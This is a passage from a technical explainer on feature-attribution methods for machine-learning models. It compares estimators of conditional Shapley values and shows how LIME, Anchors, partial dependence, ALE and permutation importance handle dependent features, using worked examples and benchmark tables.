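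How much this matters depends on the size and shape of Z. A very large region gives marginal credits and little protection. In an experiment where x₂ closely followed a wave-shaped function of x₁, the credits for the unused x₂ drifted away from zero when Z covered only 80 per cent of the data. When features are strongly dependent, even a well-chosen region is so thin that a known feature nearly determines the missing ones. ManifoldShap's credits are then close to the conditional ones, so the compromise offers least in the cases where the marginal and conditional approaches disagree most. At a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap gave almost the same credits as the conditional approach, and in the binary example with two equal features it gives exactly the conditional credits, ¼ each.

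The definition also requires the case being explained to lie inside Z. An outlier like those in Frye and colleagues' experiment might fall outside Z, in which case ManifoldShap could not explain it.

Finally, Z must be estimated. *RelShap* (2026) warns that the explanations may depend on how well a classifier identifies realistic inputs. In one test by Taufiq and colleagues, the dependence was mild. The test used 50 features, with a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, and a model that used only x₁ on realistic inputs. ManifoldShap gave x₁ the most credit in 81.0 per cent of cases with the exact density of the data, and in 79.9 per cent with a crude estimate from a briefly trained neural network. The method needs only a yes-or-no decision about each input, which is easier to get right than the full conditional distribution.

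## How is the distribution of the missing features estimated, and how large are the errors?

The conditional approach requires estimating the model's average output given each set of known features. A model with n features has 2ⁿ − 2 of these averages to estimate for each case, excluding the two easy sets where nothing or everything is known. With ten features, that is 1,022. KernelSHAP reduces the number by sampling only some of the sets, but this doesn't make any of the averages easier to estimate.

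The harder problem is that few people in the data match the known features exactly. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank customer with a credit score of 3.879 and an income of $112,643. Probably nobody else in the data has both values. Grouping values into ranges helps only when few features are known. If five independent features each have ten equally common ranges, there are 100,000 combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 applicants has an average of one applicant per hundred combinations.

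Every estimator therefore has to rely on cases that are similar rather than identical in the known features, or assume a shape for the distribution. Some estimators draw the missing values from an estimated conditional distribution and run f on the completed inputs. Others train a regression that predicts f's output directly from the known features.

### Drawing the missing values

The simplest assumption is that the features are jointly normal, or Gaussian. The training data supply their means μ and their covariance matrix Σ. Given the known features, the missing ones are then also normal, with mean and covariance

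$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\mid S} = \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

Σ with subscript S̄S is the part of the matrix that holds the covariances between missing and known features. Suppose, in thousands of euros, that incomes average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, debts average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 20 × 5 = 50. For an applicant with debts of 15, the expected income is 50 + (50/25) × (15 − 10) = 60, and the variance falls from 400 to 400 − 50²/25 = 300. The method draws a few hundred incomes from this distribution, runs f on each and averages the outputs.

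Incomes aren't normally distributed, because a few people earn far more than the rest. For features like this, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* also proposes a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's distribution as it is in the data and assumes normality only for the dependence between features.

1. Convert each value to its rank in the data, and the rank to the standard normal value with that rank. An income above those of 97.7 per cent of applicants becomes 2.
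2. Draw the missing values on this normal scale, using the formulas above.
3. Convert the draws back, so that a 2 becomes the income that exceeds 97.7 per cent of incomes.

A Gaussian copula still restricts how features can depend on each other, because it treats high and low values symmetrically and makes joint extremes rare. Vine copulas, which combine many two-feature copulas, are more flexible. Gnasso uses copulas to estimate global conditional importance, with confidence intervals, and proves an upper bound on the bias from choosing the wrong copula. The bound is proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so reducing the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound.

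Aas, Jullum and Løland also propose an empirical method that assumes no particular distribution. It takes the missing values from real cases, as the marginal approach does, but gives more weight to cases that resemble the applicant on the known features:

$$D_S(x, x^{(k)}) = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S - x^{(k)}_S)^{\top}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - x^{(k)}_S)}{|S|}}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x, x^{(k)})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

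$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f(x_S,\, x^{(k)}_{\bar S})}{\sum_k w_k}$$

D is the distance between the applicant and case k, scaled by how much the known features vary and how they correlate. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. A very small σ puts nearly all the weight on a few cases, so the estimate is noisy. If σ is very large, all cases count equally, which is the marginal approach. Aas, Jullum and Løland either choose σ with a statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity or set it to 0.1.

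The empirical method works well when up to about three features are known. With more, even the nearest cases are far away, so a combined method uses the Gaussian method for larger sets. In a test with ten skewed features and a model of boosted trees, the combined method's credits had an average absolute error of 0.199 against the exact conditional values, compared with 0.307 for the empirical method alone, 0.377 for the Gaussian method and 1.182 for marginal draws. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which is sometimes described as taking dependence into account, had an error of 1.181.

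Conditional inference trees can handle categories such as occupation directly, which neither normal distributions nor this distance can do. For each set S of known features, the method grows a separate tree that uses those features to split the training cases into groups within which the missing features no longer depend noticeably on the known ones. It then draws the missing values from the training cases in the applicant's group.

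A single variational autoencoder can handle every set of missing features. Its encoder network compresses a case into a few hidden numbers, and its decoder network rebuilds the case from them. Frye and colleagues add a third network that sees only the known features and learns to produce hidden numbers like those the encoder gets from the complete case. To explain a prediction, they draw hidden numbers from the third network, and the decoder turns these into values for the missing features.

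### Predicting the model's output from the known features

The conditional average is the guess of f's output with the smallest expected squared error, so an ordinary least-squares regression can estimate it. If a regression g_S(x_S) is flexible enough to fit each combination of known values separately, minimising the squared error over the whole population gives the conditional average for each combination. In the earlier loan example, regressing the model's predictions on housing gives 7 per cent for owners and 13 per cent for renters.

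The regression predicts f's output, not whether the applicant defaulted, so it still describes the model being explained. It also never runs f on an invented input, since it needs only one prediction per training case, and recorded predictions would be enough. Sampling methods, however, can produce off-data inputs if they estimate the conditional distribution poorly.

One option is to train a separate regression for each set of known features. Any type of regression will do, but 14 features require 16,382 regressions. The alternative is to train a single surrogate model for all sets. Repeating every case with each set of features hidden in turn expands 1,000 cases to 254,000 training rows if there are 8 features, and to more than 65 million if there are 16. Neural surrogates avoid this expansion by hiding sets at random.

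### Too little smoothing and too much

Zhao and colleagues split the error of an estimated credit into observation bias, which would disappear with unlimited data, and structural bias, which would remain. An estimator smooths the data when it lets dissimilar cases influence each other's averages. Less smoothing usually increases observation bias and reduces structural bias.

With too little smoothing, an estimator can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. An example is the model f = 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features. In a dataset of 100 cases, one has x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, and no other case has either value. An estimator that uses only exact matches has just this case to work with, so it estimates an output of 10 whether x₁ or x₂ is known. Since the average output is about 0, x₁ gets a credit of ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 5. The correct credit is 0,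 because the model doesn't use x₁ and x₁ is independent of x₂.

Too much smoothing removes real dependence from the estimate. In the earlier example with f = 2x₁ and a correlation of 0.8, knowing only x₂ = 1 should raise the expected output to 1.6. The empirical method with a very large σ leaves it at 0, no matter how much data there is.

A flexible surrogate model can make the first mistake even with a large dataset. Zhao and colleagues added a column of pure noise to data on hourly bicycle rentals and to US census data. The noise was centred on 0 in 99.9 per cent of cases and on 10 in the rest, so only about 15 of the 15,379 training cases in the bicycle data had values near 10. The surrogate gave the noise high credit when explaining cases with such values. On the census data, the surrogate's credits still changed noticeably when the training set grew from 10,000 cases to all 32,561, whereas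 marginal credits had settled by about 1,000 cases.

With the conditional approach, an unused feature can get credit because it is correlated with a used one or because the estimator is wrong, and the user can't tell which from the credit alone. Marginal credits don't have this problem, because they satisfy the dummy property.

But the surrogate did capture dependence that the marginal approach missed. When the census data listed working time in both hours and minutes, marginal draws gave all the credit to hours. The surrogate gave credit to both columns, but unequally, whereas exact conditional credits would be equal.

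### Errors when the right answer is known

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared these estimators on simulated data. The researchers drew eight normally distributed features, with a correlation ρ of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring features and weaker correlations between those further apart. The outcomes ranged from a weighted sum of the features to a mixture of cosines and interactions. They trained each model on 1,000 cases and explained its predictions for 250 others. Because they knew the features' distribution, they could compute the true conditional credits almost exactly and measure each estimator's average absolute error.

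Marginal draws were among the best methods when the features were independent, as expected, but were often the worst when the correlation was 0.9. In a similar test by Aas, Jullum and Løland with three normally distributed features and a linear model, every alternative beat marginal draws once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

For dependent features, the Gaussian and copula methods were the most accurate in most of the simulations, partly because the features were normally distributed. When Olsen and colleagues repeated the tests with skewed, heavy-tailed features from a Burr distribution, the Gaussian method did worse. A method that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate, and the variational autoencoder was generally second.

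Projection pursuit regression, which sums smooth functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the features, was often the best of the separate regressions. It did especially well at high correlations. Linear regression was the most accurate method for a linear model with dependent features, but it did badly when the model contained interactions. Marginal draws improved relative to the other methods when there were only 100 training cases, because that was too little data to learn the dependence between features.

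The running times also differ greatly. In one experiment, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time to explain the 250 predictions. Almost all of that time was spent evaluating f 15,875,000 times (250 predictions × 254 feature sets × 250 draws). Projection pursuit regression took 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 predictions in less than a second. The two neural surrogates took about 7.5 and 14 hours, mostly because Olsen and colleagues tried several settings for each. They tuned many of the regressions but none of the sampling methods, which gave the regressions some advantage in accuracy.

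### Scoring an estimate without knowing the answer

Nobody knows the true conditional credits for real data. Frye and colleagues therefore proposed a score, now called MSE_v, that needs only f's outputs on real cases. Olsen and colleagues compute it as

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v = \frac{1}{2^n-2}\sum_{S}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big(f(x^{(i)}) - \hat v(S, x^{(i)})\Big)^2$$

The first sum runs over all sets except the empty and the full one, T is the number of test cases, and v̂ is the estimated value function. The score measures how well the estimate predicts f's output when some features are hidden. It works because the earlier split of the squared error into two parts also holds on average over all cases:

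$$\mathbb{E}\big(f(X)-\hat v\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big(f(X)-v\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big(v-\hat v\big)^2$$

Here v is the true conditional average, and the last part is the estimator's error. The part before it is the same for every estimator, so the estimate closest to v has the lowest score.

MSE_v normally can't reach zero, because the known features don't fully determine the output. In the loan example, even the correct average for homeowners has an expected squared error of 16. This unavoidable error is usually unknown, so we can use MSE_v to rank estimators but not to tell how close the best one is to the correct average.

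Frye and colleagues' drug survey is an exception, because its ten yes-or-no features made exact matching possible. The best achievable score was 0.0436. Their neural surrogate scored 0.0441, their variational autoencoder 0.0536 and marginal draws 0.0634. Subtracting the unavoidable 0.0436 leaves an error of 0.0005 for the surrogate and 0.0198 for marginal draws, about 40 times as much.

Marginal draws score poorly on dependent data even when they give the exact marginal average. In the earlier example, f = 2x₁ and the correlation is 0.8. When x₁ is known, both approaches predict the output exactly. When only x₂ is known, the conditional average is 1.6x₂, with an expected squared error of 1.44, and the marginal average is 0, with an error of 4. Averaged over the two sets, the score is 0.72 for the conditional approach and 2 for the marginal one. The marginal credits for the case (1, 1), which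 are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, still correctly describe how the program responds to its inputs.

MSE_v therefore compares estimates of the conditional average and can't be used to determine whether the conditional average is the right target. Using it to argue against the marginal approach would assume that the conditional answer is correct. The experiments of Janzing and colleagues have the same problem in reverse, since they took the marginal answer as correct. Gnasso, who works with conditional values, also regards the two approaches as measuring different quantities.

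The score also measures errors in v rather than in the credits, and errors in v can partly cancel in the Shapley formula. In the simulations, ranking the methods by either kind of error gave very similar results. The Shapley formula also gives each size of set the same total weight, whereas Olsen and colleagues count every set equally, and with 14 features, 82 per cent of the sets have between five and nine known features. An estimator could therefore score well despite making larger errors on the small and large sets.

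### Scores and running times on real data

Olsen and colleagues used MSE_v on four public datasets:

- Abalone: 4,177 shellfish, with seven body measurements whose average correlation is 0.89. The model is a projection pursuit regression that predicts age.
- Diabetes: 442 patients and ten features with moderate correlations. The model, which predicts how far the disease has progressed, is linear in the features.
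- Red wine: 1,599 wines and 11 chemical measurements, mostly skewed and weakly correlated. A random forest predicts a quality score.
- Census: 30,162 people and 14 features, many of them categories. Boosted trees predict whether a person earns over $50,000.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Lars Olsen and Dennis Christensen, February 2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. Given a table of training cases and some new cases, TabPFN predicts the outcomes for the new cases without further training. For each set S, Olsen and Christensen gave it the columns in S and f's outputs. This makes separate neural regressions practical, because nobody has to train thousands of networks.

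The table shows scores, with running times in brackets. Lower scores are better, but scores aren't comparable between datasets because the models' outputs have different units.

| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 8.679 (1 min) | 0.196 (38 s) | 0.145 (4 h) | 0.041 (1 h) |
| Empirical | 1.540 (4 min) | 0.143 (15 s) | 0.088 (2.6 h) | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 (4 min) | 0.127 (3 min) | 0.118 (4 h) | – |
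| Gaussian copula | 1.223 (15 min) | 0.127 (11 min) | 0.107 (5 h) | – |
| Conditional inference trees | 1.393 (8 min) | 0.158 (7 min) | 0.102 (1 h) | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 (2.6 h) | 0.128 (22 min) | 0.093 (6 h) | 0.027 (5.5 days) |
| Projection pursuit, separate | 1.169 (2 min) | 0.126 (5 min) | 0.129 (25 min) | 0.032 (14.5 days) |
| Random forest, separate | 1.239 (1.2 h) | 0.143 (1 h) | 0.071 (9 h) | 0.027 (99 days) |
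| Boosted trees, separate | 1.190 (6 min) | 0.135 (19 min) | 0.082 (1.7 h) | 0.026 (35 days) |
| Neural surrogate (Olsen's version) | 1.169 (3.9 days) | 0.135 (1.5 h) | 0.130 (24 h) | 0.045 (3.5 days) |
| TabPFN 2.5, separate, one pass | 1.138 (32 s) | 0.126 (4 min) | 0.142 (8 min) | 0.029 (11 h) |

The TabPFN times are elapsed times on a graphics card, while the others are processor times, so the table exaggerates TabPFN's speed advantage. The older methods also used a larger computer for their census runs than for their other runs.

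On the abalone data, marginal draws are far from the conditional average, and every other method in the table removes most of the error. On the diabetes data, chance variation in seven patients could reorder the leading methods, since their scores differ by 0.001 or 0.002 and come from about 110 test patients. Linear regression also scored 0.126 there, after 1.9 seconds of computing. This is unsurprising because the model is linear and the features are roughly normal, so the conditional average is roughly linear too.

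The form of f matters a lot on the wine data. A random forest's output changes in jumps, which tree-based regressions fit better than smooth curves do. The separate forests scored 0.071, compared with 0.129 for projection pursuit regression.

TabPFN is also weakest on models that aren't smooth. On the census data it scored 0.029, against 0.026 for tree-based methods, which fits Olsen and Christensen's description of it as only marginally worse on such models. Their description doesn't fit the wine data, where the best version of TabPFN scored 0.129, only about a fifth of the way from marginal draws to the forests. With smooth models, its results are excellent. On a version of the abalone data that includes the animals' sex, it improved on the best earlier score by about 3 per cent and took four minutes, compared with almost 12 hours for the autoencoder.

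A poor estimate of the conditional average can be less accurate than marginal draws. On the census data, the neural surrogate in the table scored 0.045 and one built to Frye and colleagues' design scored 0.085, compared with 0.041 for marginal draws. Frye and colleagues reported the opposite on census data with a different model, where their surrogate scored 0.0250 and marginal draws scored 0.0344. They tuned their network and trained it for longer, so a surrogate's quality seems to depend heavily on how carefully it is trained.

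TabPFN also did worse as a single surrogate than as separate regressions. When Olsen and Christensen gave it complete training cases and marked the applicant's missing features as missing, one version scored 6.5 on the abalone data. They suspect that its artificial training data seldom contained empty columns. Adding training cases with the same features hidden, and running TabPFN once for each number of known features, reduced the score to 1.163. However, the version they used accepts only 50,000 rows by default, which leaves few examples for each set of known features when there are many features.

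### Choosing an estimator

Few methods do better than the Gaussian method when the features are continuous and close to normal, but the copula method is safer when individual features are skewed. Taking a feature's logarithm or raising it to a power can sometimes bring it closer to normal. If the distribution is unknown or some features are categorical, Olsen and colleagues recommend an autoencoder, conditional inference trees or separate regressions.

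A separate regression should resemble the model it explains. TabPFN and projection pursuit regression are accurate and fast for a smooth model, while a forest or boosted trees suit a model made of trees. An auditor who can only query a model may not know which kind it is. But MSE_v can be computed from the model's outputs alone, so the auditor can try several estimators and keep the one with the lowest MSE_v on cases that none of them were trained on.

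The choice of method also depends on how many explanations and models there are. A trained regression suits a bank that explains thousands of decisions a day from one model, because most of the computation happens in advance and each explanation is then almost immediate. TabPFN is an exception because its computation happens at prediction time. A researcher who compares several models on the same data may prefer a sampling method, because the distribution of the missing features doesn't depend on the model, so the same draws can be reused for each one.

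With many more than 14 features, it becomes impossible to fit a separate regression for every set of features. The remaining options are to fit a single surrogate or autoencoder, use only a sample of the sets, or treat each group of related features as a single player. Olsen and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as the number of features grows, but they tested at most 14.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that the R package shapr computes conditional Shapley values. Its users still have to choose an estimator, so two people who report conditional Shapley values for the same model and applicant can get different credits.

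## What do LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance assume?

Many popular explanation methods don't compute Shapley values, but they also need a removal rule. The software usually sets this rule by default, and few users choose it themselves.

### LIME on tables

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a linear model to f's outputs for inputs around the case being explained. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default version for tables of numbers.

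1. It cuts the range of each feature into four bins that hold equal numbers of training cases.
2. It invents 5,000 cases. For each feature separately, it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from a normal distribution truncated at the bin's edges.
3. It runs f on each invented case and records, for every feature, a 1 if the value is in the same bin as the real applicant's value and a 0 if it isn't.
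4. It gives each invented case the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of zeros. The kernel width ν is √(0.75n) by default, for n features.
5. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts f's output from the ones and zeros. The coefficients are the explanation.

Step 2 is roughly the independent-draws rule, so LIME can query the model on a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

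Step 4 should make the explanation local, but with the default width it has little effect. An invented case that differs from the applicant on every feature has k = n, so its weight is exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, however many features there are. That is about half the weight of a case that matches the applicant on every feature.

If the width is very large, all weights are equal, and with enough samples the coefficient of feature j approaches

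$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde X)\mid \tilde X_j \text{ in the applicant's bin}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde X)\big]\Big)$$

Here p is the number of bins and X̃ is an invented case. Apart from the factor in front, the expression is the change in v when feature j becomes known first, if features are drawn independently and only j's bin is known, not its exact value.

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature doesn't depend on the kernel width. It equals the model's own coefficient times the average difference between the mean of the applicant's bin and the means of the other bins. In both linear and nonlinear models, features that f never uses get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. In the earlier example with f = 2x₁ and a correlation of 0.8, LIME would therefore give x₂ zero, as the marginal approach does.

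The choice of bins can also distort the coefficients. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and f contains the term βx. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An applicant with a value of 0.1 is in the third bin, so the coefficient is β(10 + 5 − 5)/3, or about 3.3β. An applicant with −0.1 is in the second bin and gets about −3.3β, although the model treats the two almost identically. With five bins, both applicants are in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, so the feature's coefficient is 0 in both explanations, whatever the size of β. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate this on a linear model with ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

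LIME gives applicants in the same bins the same explanation, up to sampling noise, even if f gives them different outputs. Its coefficients, unlike Shapley values, therefore can't add up to f's output for every applicant.

The width matters for nonlinear models. In wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature whose coefficient changed sign with the width, so the feature seemed to raise the output at some widths and lower it at others. Very small widths push all coefficients towards zero, because only cases in the applicant's own bins keep any weight. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for stability and consider the default satisfactory, but a large width also makes the explanation much less local.

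Garreau and von Luxburg's first analysis of LIME, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), covers a variant that weights cases by their actual distance from the applicant and draws every feature from one normal distribution. In this variant, the width of the weighting function affects the coefficients even for linear models. One example explains the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which has ten features, eight of them unused. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the model depends equally strongly on both. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero. The default version doesn't have this particular flaw, so different versions of LIME can fail in different ways.

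### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, also proposed explanations in the form of rules. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) starts from the idea that a good explanation should let people predict what the model will do. Their later method, Anchors, looks for a rule such as "income above 50,000 euros and no missed payments" that nearly guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take.

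*MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version, defines a rule's precision and coverage. Precision is the share of invented cases satisfying the rule for which f makes the same decision as for the applicant. Coverage is the share of all invented cases that satisfy the rule. Among the rules that describe the applicant and have precision above a threshold, the method looks for one with the largest coverage. Since it estimates precision from a sample, it requires only a high probability that the precision is above the threshold.

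Both quantities depend on the distribution of the invented cases. In the earlier example of 100 loan applicants, 80 per cent of homeowners have a high income, compared with 50 per cent of all applicants. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, and the method has to explain the approval of a homeowner. The rule "owns a home" has a precision of 80 per cent if the method draws income from its distribution among homeowners, and 50 per cent if it draws income from its distribution among all applicants. With a threshold of 75 per cent, home ownership is therefore an acceptable explanation under the conditional approach, even though the model doesn't use it, but not under the marginal approach. The rule "high income" has a precision of 100 per cent under both approaches.

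The definition of Anchors permits either distribution, but Sarpong and Commey describe the one Anchors uses as closely related to LIME's. The precision users see may therefore not be the share of real applicants who would get the same decision.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001. To find the height of the curve at an income of 40,000 euros, the software sets everybody's income to 40,000, leaves their other features alone and averages the outputs:

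$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\big(x,\, x^{(k)}_{-j}\big)$$

The subscript −j stands for all features except j, and m is the number of cases. This is the marginal value function with only feature j known.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is one term of this sum. It traces f's output for a single person as income varies and the other features stay at that person's values. Averaging everyone's ICE curves gives the partial dependence plot. Despite their name, ICE curves don't use a conditional distribution.

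For a linear model, partial dependence and ICE curves are straight lines whose slope is the feature's coefficient, however strongly the features depend on each other. For flexible models, parts of the curves can describe combinations of feature values that no real person has. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) suggests drawing an ICE curve solid only over the values that are plausible for that person, which requires estimating the conditional distribution. The paper warns against averaging only the solid parts, because different people would then contribute at different points along the curve, and effects of other features would look like effects of the plotted feature, such as income.

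That average would resemble an M plot, which shows the average output among cases that have, or nearly have, the given value of the feature. "M" stands for marginal, but in the terminology used here an M plot is the conditional value function with one feature known. For f = 2x₁ and a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and x₂, the M plot of x₂, which f does not use, is a line with slope 1.6, while its partial dependence plot is flat.

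### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, to avoid the faults of both plots. (The journal version of 2020 has Zhu as co-author.) ALE averages small changes in the output instead of the output itself:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{z_0}^{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\, X_j = z\right] dz \;-\; \text{constant}$$

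The lower limit z₀ is just below the smallest value in the data, and the constant makes the curve average zero. In practice, the software needs no derivatives. It cuts the feature's range into short intervals. For each real case in an interval, it sets the feature to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, keeps the other features unchanged, and subtracts the second output from the first. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right.

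ALE computes the slope at an income of 40,000 euros using only people who earn about that much, so the location of each small step follows the conditional distribution. But the other features stay fixed during the step, so the income curve leaves out any change in the prediction that a change in debt would cause. A feature the model doesn't use always has a flat ALE curve, as it does with partial dependence.

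A small example shows how partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) differ. Suppose the data contain four cases, (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The model outputs x₁ + x₂ when the two features differ by at most 1, and 12 when they differ by more, which never happens in the data. The partial dependence at x₁ = 1 is the average of f(1, 1), f(1, 2), f(1, 3) and f(1, 4), which is (2 + 3 + 12 + 12)/4 = 7.25. At x₁ = 2 it is (3 + 4 + 5 + 12)/4 = 6. The ALE step from 1 to 2 uses only the case (2, 2) and equals f(2, 2) − f(1, 2) = 4 − 3 = 1.

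| Change since x₁ = 1 | Partial dependence | M plot | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At x₁ = 2 | −1.25 | 2 | 1 |
| At x₁ = 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| At x₁ = 4 | 2.5 | 6 | 3 |

Near the data, raising x₁ by 1 with x₂ fixed adds 1 to the output. Only ALE recovers this effect. The M plot shows twice that effect because x₂ rises along with x₁. Partial dependence shows a decrease at first, which comes entirely from inputs that never occur.

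Apley obtained similar results with trained models. The data were 200 cases close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂². For a decision tree with 100 leaves, the ALE curves were close to the true straight line and the true parabola. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was far too high at small values, where it relied on the tree's outputs in a region with no data. The two M plots were nearly identical, since each mixed the effects of both features. Apley then trained a neural network on each of 50 new datasets with noise in the outcome. The ALE curves were accurate every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

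ALE also needs only two queries per case, while partial dependence needs one query per case for every point on the curve. A partial dependence curve with 50 points therefore needs 25 times as many queries as ALE.

ALE is harder to interpret when features interact. For f = x₁x₂ and two standard normal features with correlation 0.8, the partial dependence of x₁ is zero everywhere. The slope of f in x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.8z at x₁ = z, so the ALE curve is the parabola 0.4(x₁² − 1). (The paper gives twice this, apparently because of a missing factor of one half.) The parabola reflects x₂'s tendency to have the same sign as x₁, which the flat line hides. However, a reader could mistake it for a quadratic term in the model. When the interaction is strong, Apley advises against interpreting a single feature's curve without it.

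ALE's small steps reduce extrapolation but do not eliminate it. If two features are always equal, changing only one of them, even slightly, produces a point outside the data. ALE therefore still gives different results for the earlier models 2x₁ and 2x₂.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature across a whole dataset. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001. The software shuffles one column, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's income, and records how much the model's average error rises:

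$$\mathrm{VI}_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[\ell\big(f(x^{(k)}_{\text{shuffled } j}),\, y^{(k)}\big) - \ell\big(f(x^{(k)}),\, y^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

Permutation importance shuffles feature j, which draws its values from their marginal distribution while all other features stay known. Partial dependence also draws missing features from their marginal distribution, but it keeps only one feature known and treats all others as missing.

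For a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error, the expected importance is 2βⱼ² times the variance of the feature. Correlation plays no part in this formula. Hooker and Mentch show that it does matter for more flexible models. They simulated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

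Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases at a time and ranked the features by permutation importance. All features are independent except x₁ and x₂, which follow a Gaussian copula with a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.1.

With no correlation, the features ranked in the order of their coefficients for all three types of model. With a correlation of 0.9, x₁ and x₂ ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅ for the forests and neural networks, although all five have the same coefficient. They often also ranked above x₉, which has a larger one. The order stayed correct for the linear models.

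In a second simulation, a large enough sample corrected the ranks only when the correlation was weak. The features x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, so their average rank should have been 4, counting up from the least important. With strong correlation, their average rank fell as the sample grew to 5,000 cases but never below 5.

Hooker and Mentch trace the mistake to extrapolation, using a simpler outcome that depends only on x₁. Shuffling creates inputs with a large x₁ and a small x₂. A tree has no training data there, so it predicts the average outcome of training cases from one end of the diagonal or the other. The forest's output in that corner therefore varies with x₂, and shuffling x₂ raises the prediction error even though x₂ has no effect on the outcome. With neural networks, the problem is instead that outputs in the empty corners vary widely from one training run to the next.

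Hooker and Mentch compare the importances with the coefficients of the rule that generated the data. The forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so permutation importance describes the forest correctly even though it misdescribes the rule. This is the same disagreement as the one between the marginal and conditional approaches, and the simulation can't settle it. But most people who publish a ranking of features want to know about the world, and the simulation shows that permutation importance can seriously mislead them.

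### Why importance may need a second model

Hooker and Mentch recommend several replacements for plain shuffling:

- Draw the feature from its distribution given all the others, and run the old model on the result.
- Remove the feature, train a new model and compare the errors.
- Shuffle the feature, train a new model on the shuffled data and compare the errors.

The first needs a model of the feature given the others, and the other two need a second model of the outcome. The title of a 2021 version, with Zhou as third author, states the conclusion that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The trained model can't supply the missing information because its outputs don't show which combinations of features occur.

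In the simulation, these replacements ranked the features in the same order for every model type. Correlation lowered the importance of x₁ and x₂ instead of raising it, because each can partly stand in for the other. For a linear model with linear dependence between the features, drawing a feature conditionally on the others gives an importance of 2βⱼ² times the part of its variance that the others can't predict. If each feature has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.8, that part is 0.36, so the importance falls from 2βⱼ² to 0.72βⱼ².

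If one feature exactly duplicates another, both get an importance of zero, even if the model would be useless without the pair. Hooker and Mentch therefore suggest removing pairs of correlated features together and retraining. Retraining also changes what is measured, from how much the bank's existing model relies on a feature to how much the feature helps someone who can build a new model. An auditor who can only query the existing model would have to use conditional draws.

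The choice also matters on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on 14 features to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but quite low when they retrained the model after shuffling. An analyst who used the first ranking to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

### Shuffling only what the other features can't predict

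*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to draw a feature's value conditionally without estimating a full distribution.

1. Convert every feature to a standard normal scale through its ranks, as a Gaussian copula does.
2. Predict the chosen feature from all the others with a flexible regression. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted values.
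3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale and measure the rise in the model's error.

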